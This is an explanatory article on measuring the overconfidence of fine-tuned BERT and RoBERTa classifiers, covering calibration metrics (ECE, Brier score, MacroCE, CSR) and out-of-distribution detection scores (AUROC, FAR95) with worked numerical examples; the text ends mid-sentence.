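# Overconfidence of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in text classification

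## What does it mean for a fine-tuned BERT classifier to be overconfident?

BERT and RoBERTa are neural networks for processing text. Researchers at Google introduced BERT in 2018, and a team mostly at Facebook introduced RoBERTa, a version with improved training, in 2019. Developers fine-tune these networks for a particular job, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, by training them a little further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier takes in a text and returns a probability for each class. It is overconfident when the probabilities it gives its answers are higher than its accuracy justifies, for instance when they average 95% but only 85% of the answers are correct. A related fault is that the classifier may put nearly all its probability on one class even when the text belongs to none of them.

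Two papers from 2020 reported different results for classifiers of this kind. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that the probabilities from BERT and RoBERTa matched accuracy fairly well on text like the training data. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, reported severe overconfidence on similar text and on text from outside the training classes.

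### From pre-training to a classifier

BERT's first round of training, called pre-training, needs no labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and picked 15% of the positions at random. The network had to predict the original token at each of those positions from the words on both sides. In their example, the chosen word is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". The procedure replaces it with a blank symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. This mixture keeps the network from depending on the blank symbol, which never appears in later use. A network trained this way is called a masked language model. BERT's second pre-training task was to predict whether one passage followed another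 in the source.

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked-word task but changed most of the rest of the pre-training. They dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, chose new positions to mask each time a text was repeated, and trained in much larger batches on 160 GB of text, where BERT had used 16 GB. They concluded that BERT had been trained too little. On MNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the large RoBERTa reached 90.2% accuracy against 86.6% for the large BERT. Because the two models share an architecture, any difference in how well their probabilities match their accuracy must come from the pre-training or from the token vocabulary, which also changed.

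Turning BERT or RoBERTa into a classifier requires adding only a small layer to the network. Every input starts with a special marker, and the network computes a vector for that marker (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) that represents the whole text. The new layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights with one row per class. For three classes, this adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the 110 million already in the network. The layer outputs one raw score per class, and these scores are called logits.

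### One sentence, from text to probability

Take a shop that uses such a classifier to sort customer messages into delivery, returns and billing. A customer writes "My parcel still hasn't arrived", and suppose the logits come out as 4 for delivery, 1 for returns and 0 for billing. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

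pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The exponentials here are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, and the probabilities are therefore 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounding makes them add to 1.01). The predicted class is delivery. The classifier's confidence is 0.94, the probability of the class it predicts. Nothing in this arithmetic draws on a record of how often such predictions turned out right. The 0.94 is a rescaled score, and whether anyone should read it as a 94% chance is an empirical question.

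Fine-tuning, or training on labelled examples, uses the same probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If delivery is correct, its probability of about 0.94 gives a loss of about 0.07. If billing is correct, the loss is about 4.1. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. So if delivery is correct, a training step on this message pushes the delivery logit up in proportion to 0.06 and the other two down in proportion to 0.05 and 0.02. The correction passes back through the new layer and every layer of the pre-trained network, shifting all 110 million weights slightly. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps raising confidence in answers that are already right, which is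 one suspected cause of overconfidence.

Fine-tuning BERT takes much less time than pre-training it. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over each training set in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They estimated that reproducing any result in their paper from the pre-trained model would take an hour or less on one of Google's Cloud TPUs. Pre-training had taken four days on several of them.

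The confidence of a finished classifier is easy to change. Dividing every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax gives

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 2 the logits in the example become 2, 0.5 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Returns | 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Billing | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

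A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect, so T = 0.5 would raise the delivery probability to 0.997. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a very high temperature brings the probability of each of the K classes close to 1/K, while a temperature close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the top class. The order of the classes stays the same at any temperature, so delivery remains the prediction and the classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

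### Confidence against accuracy

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the usual formal version, in which a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A classifier is overconfident when its predictions are correct less often than its confidence implies. If it were calibrated, about eighty of every hundred predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 would be correct. This definition applies to groups of predictions, so a single wrong answer at 0.94 doesn't show that a classifier is overconfident. A calibrated classifier also gets about six in a hundred of those wrong.

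Suppose the shop collects a thousand messages with logits of (4, 1, 0), checks them by hand, and finds that 800 labels are correct. The classifier's confidence on these messages is 0.94 and its accuracy is 0.80, so it is overconfident by 14 points. At a temperature of T = 2, its confidence would be 0.74, making it underconfident by 6 points. A temperature of about 1.65 would bring its confidence to 0.80. A real classifier can be overconfident near the top of the confidence scale and underconfident further down, and a plain average lets the two errors cancel. Expected calibration error, the most common summary figure, avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy within separate confidence bands.

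Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. In the earlier temperature example, calibration improves and then worsens again while the predicted labels stay the same. Kong and colleagues note that even random guessing can achieve zero calibration error. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses at random and always reports a confidence of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration results therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy.

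The opposite case, an accurate classifier with poor calibration, is the main worry in practice. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same hundred classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Kong and colleagues saw the same pattern in text. On newsgroup posts, a BERT classifier was more accurate than an older convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%), but its calibration error was more than twice as large.

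### What depends on the number

The most common use of confidence is to decide which cases a classifier should handle alone. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, where control should pass to a doctor when the network's confidence is low. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort survey responses at Walmart into 16 topics, and sent every response with a confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, an older large language model. Together the two models scored 97.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 96% for RoBERTa alone, and running them cost 4.4% as much as using GPT-3.5 for every response. A rule like this can only catch mistakes made with low confidence, so if an overconfident classifier gives a wrong label a confidence of 0.9, the case never reaches the second model or the doctor.

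BERT and RoBERTa are old by the field's standards, but in 2026 researchers were still fine-tuning such encoders and comparing them with large language models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller related model with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English datasets. The best encoder scored higher on news topics (F1 of 94.6 against 91.4) and slightly higher on encyclopedia categories, tied on short movie-review phrases, and scored lower on full-length film reviews (94.8 against 96.5). The encoders cost one to two orders of magnitude less to run. Stronger language models have come out since, which may have changed the accuracy results. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compared trained baselines, nearly always a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large or the similar DeBERTa-v3-large, with newer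 models built to return a decision instead of prose. With carefully tuned questions, the newer models did better in three of thirteen set-ups and worse in one, with no significant difference in the other nine. Encoders also have an advantage that bears directly on confidence, because whoever runs one can read and correct its logits, whereas commercial interfaces to language models often return only a label (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026).

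### Three kinds of text

What counts as a good confidence depends on where the text comes from, and three cases need separate treatment.

In-distribution text comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. Desai and Durrett, for example, fine-tuned BERT to predict whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, then tested it on held-out Quora pairs. BERT was right on about 90% of them. A good model's confidence on those pairs should also average about 90%, and it should match accuracy at each confidence level.

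Under domain shift, the text comes from a different source but the classes still apply. Desai and Durrett tested the same Quora classifier on pairs of tweets, which can also be labeled as paraphrases or not. Every pair still has a correct label, so confidence should still equal accuracy, as it should on familiar text. Accuracy usually falls under domain shift, and a well-calibrated model's confidence has to fall with it. On the tweets, BERT's accuracy fell only slightly, to about 88%. In another of their tests, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90% on the original dataset to 74% on text from other domains. A classifier whose confidence stayed at 90% on the new text would be overconfident by 16 points, even if it had been perfectly calibrated on the original dataset.

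Text from an unseen class fits none of the classes a classifier was trained on, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong. Kong and colleagues tested this case by training a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and testing it on posts from the other five. Confidence can't match accuracy on such posts, because accuracy is zero and the highest of K class probabilities is always at least 1/K. Kong and colleagues therefore treat equal probability for every class as the ideal, which for 15 topics means a confidence of about 0.07. If a shop's classifier sorts messages into delivery, returns and billing, and someone writes to ask whether the shop is hiring, the ideal output is 0.33 for each class. A practical system doesn't have to meet this strict ideal, as long as its confidence on such text falls below the threshold for passing a case to a person.

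Researchers often call both the second and third cases out-of-distribution, which causes confusion. The unfamiliar text in Desai and Durrett (2020), which they call out-of-domain, always has a right answer among the classes, whereas the out-of-distribution text in Kong and colleagues (2020) by definition has none.

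## How is overconfidence measured on in-distribution text?

Every in-distribution test text has a correct label among the classes, so researchers can measure overconfidence on it by comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled texts they held back from training. (Text that fits no class needs detection scores instead.)

### Expected calibration error

To compute expected calibration error, or ECE, a researcher sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, finds the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps between them, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

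ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. Desai and Durrett used ten bins. The formula covers only the class the model predicts, and tasks where a text can have several labels need another version, such as the one in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026).

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins, and that all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence.

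| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Errors | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 56 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 51 | 14 | 2.10 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 (mean) | 0.868 | 132 | | 6.35 |

The ECE is 6.35 points and the accuracy is 86.8%. Of the 132 errors, 56 are among the 800 predictions made at a confidence of 0.98, where a calibrated classifier would make 16. If a shop sent every message classified with confidence below 0.9 to a person, that person would see 76 of the errors, and the other 56 would not be reviewed.

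A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, so a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident one's lie below it. All three points in the example fall below the diagonal, and the middle one falls furthest. Yet the top bin contributes almost twice as much to the ECE as the middle bin, because it holds 800 predictions and the middle bin only 150. A plain diagram doesn't show bin sizes, which is why Si, Min and colleagues (2022) drew them alongside the accuracies in *Re-Examining Calibration*. In Desai and Durrett's diagrams, the lowest-confidence bins have an accuracy of zero, but they hold so few predictions that they barely affect the ECE.

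### Too high or too low?

A high ECE doesn't prove overconfidence without other evidence of the direction of the error, because ECE has no sign. If the confidence and accuracy columns in the table were swapped, the classifier would be underconfident in every bin and its ECE would still be 6.35. A value above zero can also come from a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out.

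The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is the simplest evidence of whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall. In the example it is 93.15 − 86.8 = 6.35 points, the same as the ECE, because every bin is overconfident. The signed gap can never be larger than the ECE, and when it is smaller, some bins are underconfident. If the middle bin had a confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.80, the ECE would stay at 6.35 but the signed gap would drop to 2.15. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports mean confidence beside accuracy so that readers can see the direction of the gap. Many papers report only accuracy and ECE, so readers have to guess the direction.

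A fitted temperature also shows the direction of the miscalibration. Researchers usually choose the T that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most probable. If the best T is above 1, lower confidence fits the labels better. In the example, the best T is about 1.54, assuming the task has two classes. This lowers the three confidences to roughly 0.93, 0.71 and 0.53 and the ECE to about 1.2 points. Some error remains because a single temperature can't close three gaps of different sizes.

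Desai and Durrett's results show why ECE alone is not enough to identify overconfidence. Their BERT had nearly equal ECEs on SNLI (2.54), where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and SWAG (2.49), where the task is to pick the most likely of four continuations of a sentence. The fitted temperatures were 1.20 on SNLI and 0.99 on SWAG, and only the SNLI temperature points to overconfidence.

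Dividing the logits by SWAG's temperature of 0.99 changes no confidence on a four-way choice by more than half a percentage point, yet Desai and Durrett report that temperature scaling cut the ECE on SWAG from 2.49 to 0.85. Averaging over five fine-tuning runs may explain this. If some runs were overconfident and others underconfident, their temperatures would average about 1, but their calibration errors would not cancel. The mean confidence of each run would show whether this happened.

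### How the bins change the answer

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrower where predictions are concentrated. The choice can change the ECE. Suppose the 800 predictions in the top bin came from two groups: 400 at a confidence of 0.97 that are right 98% of the time, and 400 at 0.99 that are right 88% of the time. Their average confidence is still 0.98 and their accuracy is still 0.93. Ten equal-width bins put all 800 together and give an ECE of 6.35, as before. Five equal-mass bins of 200 separate the two groups and give 7.15, because the slight underconfidence of one group no longer offsets part of the overconfidence of the other. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) warns that this kind of cancellation can make a bin's error look much too small.

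The type of bin may make little difference in practice. Si and colleagues computed ECE with both types of bin for their question-answering models and found similar values.

Narrower bins reduce cancellation but add noise. In the example, 25 of the 50 predictions at 0.55 are correct, where a calibrated classifier would average 27.5. Chance alone moves the accuracy of a group that small by about 7 points, so the 5-point gap may be due to chance. For the 800 predictions at 0.98, chance moves accuracy by only half a point, so the gap there is clearly real. Because ECE adds up absolute values, chance gaps in different bins accumulate, and a perfectly calibrated classifier will score above zero on a finite test set. With one prediction per bin, a calibrated classifier that always reports 0.8 would have an ECE of 32 points.

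When most of a fine-tuned classifier's predictions fall in the top bin, ECE does little more than compare overall confidence with overall accuracy. *TCE* (2023) describes this effect on tabular datasets with very uneven classes. With ten equal-width bins, all predictions from 0.9 to 1 share one bin, so a classifier could be right 99% of the time at 0.95 confidence and 90% of the time at 0.999, and the two errors would partly cancel. A difference of about one percentage point in ECE is therefore weak evidence for ranking models from papers that used different bins, or test sets of a thousand texts.

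### Brier score and log-likelihood

Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, and yᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses this version. Another version adds up the squared differences for all the classes, so Brier scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

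Negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss of fine-tuning, computed on test data:

NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. Lower is better for both measures, but they treat confident errors differently. In a two-class task, an error at a confidence of 0.98 adds 0.96 to the Brier sum and 3.9 to the log-likelihood sum. At 0.999 the figures are 0.998 and 6.9. A single prediction can never add more than 1 to the Brier sum, while its log-likelihood penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

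Both measures mix calibration with something else. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits scores of this kind into calibration error, which a later correction of the probabilities can remove, and refinement error, which is what remains after the best possible correction. When the predictions in each bin share one confidence, the split for the Brier score is exact:

Brier = Σₘ wₘ (confₘ − accₘ)² + Σₘ wₘ accₘ (1 − accₘ)

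where wₘ is the bin's share of the predictions. For the example this gives 0.103 = 0.005 + 0.098. About 95% of the Brier score would remain if every confidence were exactly right, since correct and wrong answers would still share the same bins. For log-likelihood, again assuming two classes, calibration accounts for about 0.04 of a total of 0.373.

A Brier score on its own can therefore reflect a task's difficulty more than overconfidence. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) reports Brier scores for BERT of 0.081 on Quora question pairs and 0.206 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Recalibrating the probabilities with a method that learns from held-out data how scores correspond to outcomes lowered the Brier scores to 0.068 and 0.184. Most of the difference between the tasks remained, so it probably comes more from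 BERT being less able to answer BoolQ questions than from worse calibration on them.

### The case against ECE

The Brier score and log-likelihood are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For example, if a prediction has a chance q of being right, reporting a confidence of c gives an expected Brier score of q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest (best) at c = q.

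A model can have an ECE of zero even when its probabilities are useless. Random guessing can produce this result, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that always predicting the most common class, with its share of the data as the confidence, does too. In the worked example, keeping all 1,000 predicted labels but replacing every confidence with 0.868, the overall accuracy, would also give an ECE of zero.

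| Confidence in the three bins | ECE (points) | Brier score | NLL (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.80, 0.55 (original) | 6.35 | 0.103 | 0.373 |
| 0.93, 0.66, 0.50 (equal to accuracy) | 0 | 0.098 | 0.334 |
| 0.868 throughout | 0 | 0.115 | 0.390 |

The constant version has a perfect ECE, but it does worse than the overconfident original on both proper scores. That ranking is correct, because nobody could use the constant version to decide which messages to check.

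Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that a finished classifier should be judged by expected proper scores alone, without calibration metrics. Researchers who report ECE usually print accuracy next to it, but Ferrer and Ramos object that readers still can't tell which classifier to prefer when one has the lower calibration error and the other the higher accuracy. A somewhat miscalibrated classifier may lead to better decisions than a calibrated one that carries less information. They would use calibration metrics only during development, to find out whether a correction step is worth adding. For that they recommend calibration loss, the amount by which a proper score improves when the step is added.

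Their argument is convincing for choosing between classifiers. But a Brier score of 0.103 doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident, because a less accurate but perfectly calibrated classifier could get the same score. ECE is also easier to interpret, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents as its main advantage. It is a bounded distance from perfect calibration, so a value of 6.35 points is meaningful without a comparison. Calibration loss avoids the mixing problem, but like ECE it is unsigned, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The most informative results for overconfidence are therefore the signed gap and a reliability diagram with bin sizes, with ECE as the summary and a proper score to guard against the constant-confidence trick.

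### Can high accuracy hide overconfidence?

In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism, that both ECE and the Brier score can hide overconfidence. They compared small and large transformer language models, fine-tuned to classify text, with logistic regression, a much older method that scores each class by adding up weighted input features. They treated logistic regression as the well-calibrated baseline. The transformers classified better but were markedly overconfident, yet ECE and the Brier score sometimes rated them as better calibrated than logistic regression. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to the many correct predictions, which dominate both averages and mask severe miscalibration on the errors.

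An accurate classifier can't have a large overconfidence gap, because confidence stops at 1 and so mean confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the error rate. For example, a transformer that is right 98% of the time and always reports 0.999 has an ECE of only 1.9 points, although it makes twenty times as many errors as its confidence implies. A logistic regression that is right 85% of the time and always reports 0.88 has an ECE of 3 points, but makes only a quarter more errors than implied. The transformer has the better ECE, yet its confidence would be much more misleading to anyone who treats high confidence as a reason not to check a prediction.

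Si and colleagues had seen a related pattern four years earlier. They resampled the predictions of a question-answering system built on BERT so that its accuracy was 10%, 50% or 90%. Without any recalibration, ECE fell as accuracy rose. They regarded this sensitivity as a defect and proposed MacroCE, which gives correct and wrong predictions equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ [average of (1 − c) over correct predictions + average of c over wrong ones]

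Si and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of one version of their system from 27.1 to 4.0 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but lowered MacroCE only from 43.6 to 42.5. On another dataset, scaling left every confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. They concluded that the low ECE had little practical value.

That criticism is fair, but MacroCE doesn't measure overconfidence. Its formula depends only on the difference between the average confidence of correct predictions and that of wrong ones, so subtracting 0.1 from every confidence leaves it unchanged. In the worked example, it falls only from 44.1 to 42.9 when the confidence in each bin is made to match the bin's accuracy. Si and colleagues openly changed the aim to telling correct answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity to accuracy also isn't obviously a defect.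 If a classifier still gives a confidence of 0.95 while its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its confidence has moved closer to its accuracy, and a calibration metric should improve.

### Testing the Balanced Brier Score

Fonseca and colleagues propose the Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin. With it they found substantially poorer calibration in both the small and the large transformers than the usual metrics had suggested. (The name has another use. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) it means the average of the Brier scores for the two classes.)

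The simplest formula that fits their description averages the two kinds of prediction separately in each bin and then weights the bins by size:

Σₘ wₘ · ½ [average of (1 − c)² over the correct predictions in bin m + average of c² over the wrong ones]

Their own formula may differ in detail, but this one is enough to test the idea. If all the predictions in a bin share a confidence c, and at least one is right and one is wrong, the bin's term is ½[(1 − c)² + c²]. This term doesn't depend on accuracy. It is the same whether 60% or 98% of the answers are right, and it is always lowest at c = 0.5. A classifier that reports 0.98 and is right exactly 98% of the time would score 0.480, while the overconfident classifier in the worked example, which is 86.8% accurate, would get a better (lower) score of 0.448.

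Under this formula, equal weighting penalises every confident error, including those that a calibrated classifier will inevitably make. Calibration compares confidence with how often predictions are right, and fully balancing correct and incorrect predictions within a narrow bin removes that information. Describing a model as miscalibrated "on errors" has the same problem. Even after a perfect correction, the 56 errors in the example's top bin would have a confidence of 0.93, because 93% of the predictions that look like them are correct.

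Balancing over the whole test set instead of within bins would distort the score less, but it would still distort it. In the example, a prediction with a 93% chance of being right would score best with a reported confidence of 0.67. Statisticians who study weather and economic forecasts know the general problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that a proper scoring rule stops being proper when it is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. Weighting predictions by whether they were right or wrong does this.

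This doesn't overturn the main finding of Fonseca and colleagues, which doesn't rest on the new score alone. They report that their calibration curves (reliability diagrams), which compare confidence with accuracy, also show the transformers to be overconfident. But a curve can give a bin of five predictions as much prominence as one of 800, so its agreement with a score that gives little weight to the number of correct answers is weaker support than it might seem. Logistic regression sometimes has a worse ECE, but this counts against ECE only if logistic regression was well calibrated on those datasets, which would have to be measured. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025), an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, tuned the strength of its logistic regression's penalty on large weights, and too strong a penalty can leave a classifier underconfident.

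It is possible to stress confident errors without giving up calibration. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose the Calibrated Size Ratio, which divides each error by the error rate its confidence implied:

CSR = (1/N) Σ 1/(1 − cᵢ), summed over the wrong predictions only

An error made with 0.98 confidence counts as 50, and one made with 0.55 confidence counts as about 2.2. A calibrated classifier is wrong on only one in fifty predictions at 0.98, so the weight and the frequency cancel out and the expected ratio is 1. Values above 1 indicate overconfidence on errors. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret the ratio as how many times larger the test set would have to be for a calibrated classifier to make the observed errors.

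| Confidence in the three bins | ECE (points) | Simple balanced score | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.80, 0.55 (original) | 6.35 | 0.448 | 3.11 |
| 0.93, 0.66, 0.50 (equal to accuracy) | 0 | 0.402 | 1.00 |
| 0.868 throughout | 0 | 0.385 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 throughout | 36.8 | 0.250 | 0.26 |

The balanced score is best for the classifier that reports 0.5 for everything, even though that classifier is heavily underconfident. CSR is 1 when confidence equals accuracy, and it detects both the overconfident and the underconfident classifier. By the paper's formula for chance variation, the value of 3.11 is more than ten standard deviations above 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also prove that ECE can be below 1/N while CSR is arbitrarily large, which supports the worry that a low ECE can coexist with a few dangerous errors.

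CSR has drawbacks too. One error at 0.9999 confidence among 1,000 predictions adds 10 to the ratio, so a single wrong label in the test set could determine the result. The formula is also undefined when a confidence is exactly 1. CSR gives a perfect score to a constant confidence of 0.868, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair it with a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

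## How is overconfidence measured on out-of-distribution text?

Out-of-distribution text needs two measurements, because only some of it belongs to one of the classifier's classes. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. A classifier should stay accurate on text from a new source, and it should detect text that belongs to none of its classes so that the system using it can abstain.

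Researchers can compute expected calibration error (ECE) the same way under domain shift as on text from the training domain. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned classifiers on film reviews, then used the same ten-bin formula to compute ECE on other film reviews and on restaurant reviews.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is uninformative on text from classes the model wasn't trained on. If every prediction on such text counts as wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin and the ECE equals the average confidence. With K classes, that average can't fall below 1/K, so a three-class classifier would have an ECE of at least 33%. Researchers therefore look at the confidence values directly or measure how well confidence separates such text from in-distribution text.

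Under domain shift, how well a classifier's confidence separates the original text from the new text is a poor test of overconfidence. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) describes a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews of businesses. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% on the film sentences. Its confidence barely separated the two sources, scoring 57.5% where chance is 50%. A well-calibrated model should behave this way, because it was just as accurate on the new text. Xiao and colleagues also scored their models on detecting the new domain, and suggest that results were weak in sentiment analysis and language inference because the models still predicted well there.

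### Is 1/K the right target?

Written as a formula, the ideal that Kong and colleagues set for unseen-class text is

P(Y = j) = 1/K, for every class j from 1 to K

The largest of K probabilities equals 1/K only when all of them are equal, so confidence alone shows whether an output meets the target of a uniform distribution. The target confidence is 50% for a sentiment classifier with two classes and 0.7% for the largest label set in their experiments, 134 categories of scientific article. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) describes earlier methods that used the same target. They add out-of-distribution examples to the training data and train the model towards a uniform output on them.

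The argument for this target is that the classifier has no "none of these" option, and when no class is right, equal probabilities at least don't rank any class above another.

But a uniform output isn't always what a good classifier would produce. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* divides a text's features into semantic ones, which vary with the label, and background ones, which don't. By Bayes' rule the background features cancel out:

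p(class | text) ∝ p(semantic features | class) · p(class)

If a message contains no clue to its class, its semantic features are equally likely under every class. The first factor then cancels too, leaving p(class), the share of each class in the training data. If 80% of the shop's messages are about delivery, the correct confidence for an uninformative message is 0.80. The correct confidence is 1/K only when the K classes are equally common.

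Real messages from an unseen class usually contain clues that favor one of the known classes. A question about whether the shop is hiring drivers is closer to a delivery message than to a billing one, so a classifier that has to choose among the three classes has some reason to lean towards delivery. Equal probabilities can also be right for in-distribution text, since "I have a question about my order" could belong to any of the three. A confidence near 1/K is a good reason to pass a message to a person, but it doesn't prove that the message came from an unseen class.

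The target is more useful as a reference point than as a threshold that a model must meet. With balanced classes, a confidence of 0.45 on the question about drivers would be defensible, but 0.99 would not. The number of classes also has to be reported with the result, because an average confidence of 0.50 equals the target with two classes but is 67 times too high with 134.

### AUROC and the false alarm rate

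To use confidence as a detector, a developer picks a threshold and flags every text whose confidence is below it. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, name the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as one of the three most common scores for such detectors. The curve plots the share of out-of-distribution texts caught against the share of in-distribution texts flagged by mistake, as the threshold moves. The area under it has a simpler reading, which Hendrycks and colleagues give:

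AUROC = P(confidence on a random out-of-distribution text < confidence on a random in-distribution text)

A value of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is chance.

The false alarm rate at 95% recall, or FAR95, measures detection at a single threshold, but papers use the name for two different metrics. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that it flags 95% of the out-of-distribution texts, and report the share of in-distribution texts that it also flags. Zhou and colleagues set it so that 95% of the in-distribution texts pass, and report the share of out-of-distribution texts that also pass. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found the same disagreement in research on images. It arises because some researchers treat in-distribution items as the positive class and others treat them as the negative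 class.

The difference can be large. Suppose the shop tests its classifier on 100 ordinary messages and 100 that fit no class.

| Confidence | Ordinary messages | Messages that fit no class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 60 |

Catching at least 95 of the unseen-class messages requires a threshold above 0.70, which also flags the ten ordinary messages at 0.60, so FAR95 is 10% by the first definition. To let at least 95 ordinary messages pass, the threshold can be no higher than 0.60. That also lets 40 unseen-class messages pass, so FAR95 is 40% by the second definition. The AUROC is 96% either way.

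Published figures may contain the same discrepancy. Both Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the same film-review sentences and used its confidence to detect unfamiliar text. Their average AUROCs were almost identical (88.7% and 88.9%), but their FAR95s were 43.0% and 61.3%. The two groups tested on overlapping but different sets of unfamiliar text, so the definition may explain only part of the gap.

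The second definition is closer to what a developer can do in practice, because setting its threshold requires only in-distribution text. The first needs examples of the unfamiliar text, and its threshold changes with every new test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend one fixed threshold for all test sets, chosen without looking at the out-of-distribution data in those sets. In one of their image experiments, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 4.3% of one unfamiliar set and 50.9% of another.

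### A good detector can be overconfident

AUROC and both versions of FAR95 depend only on the order of the confidences. Replacing every confidence c in the shop's table with 0.9 + 0.1c changes the four values to 0.999, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 but keeps their order. The AUROC is still 96% and the false alarm rates are still 10% and 40%, although every unseen-class message now has a confidence of at least 0.95.

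Temperature scaling can greatly lower a two-class sentiment classifier's confidence on unfamiliar text without changing its AUROC or FAR95. With two classes, confidence depends only on the size of the difference between the logits, so dividing the logits by a temperature T keeps texts in the same order of confidence. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can also change the order of some texts.

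Kong and colleagues reject AUROC as a measure of calibration for this reason. In its place they propose the Normalized Bounded Area Under the Calibration Curve (NBAUCC), which averages a detector's performance over a fixed range of thresholds:

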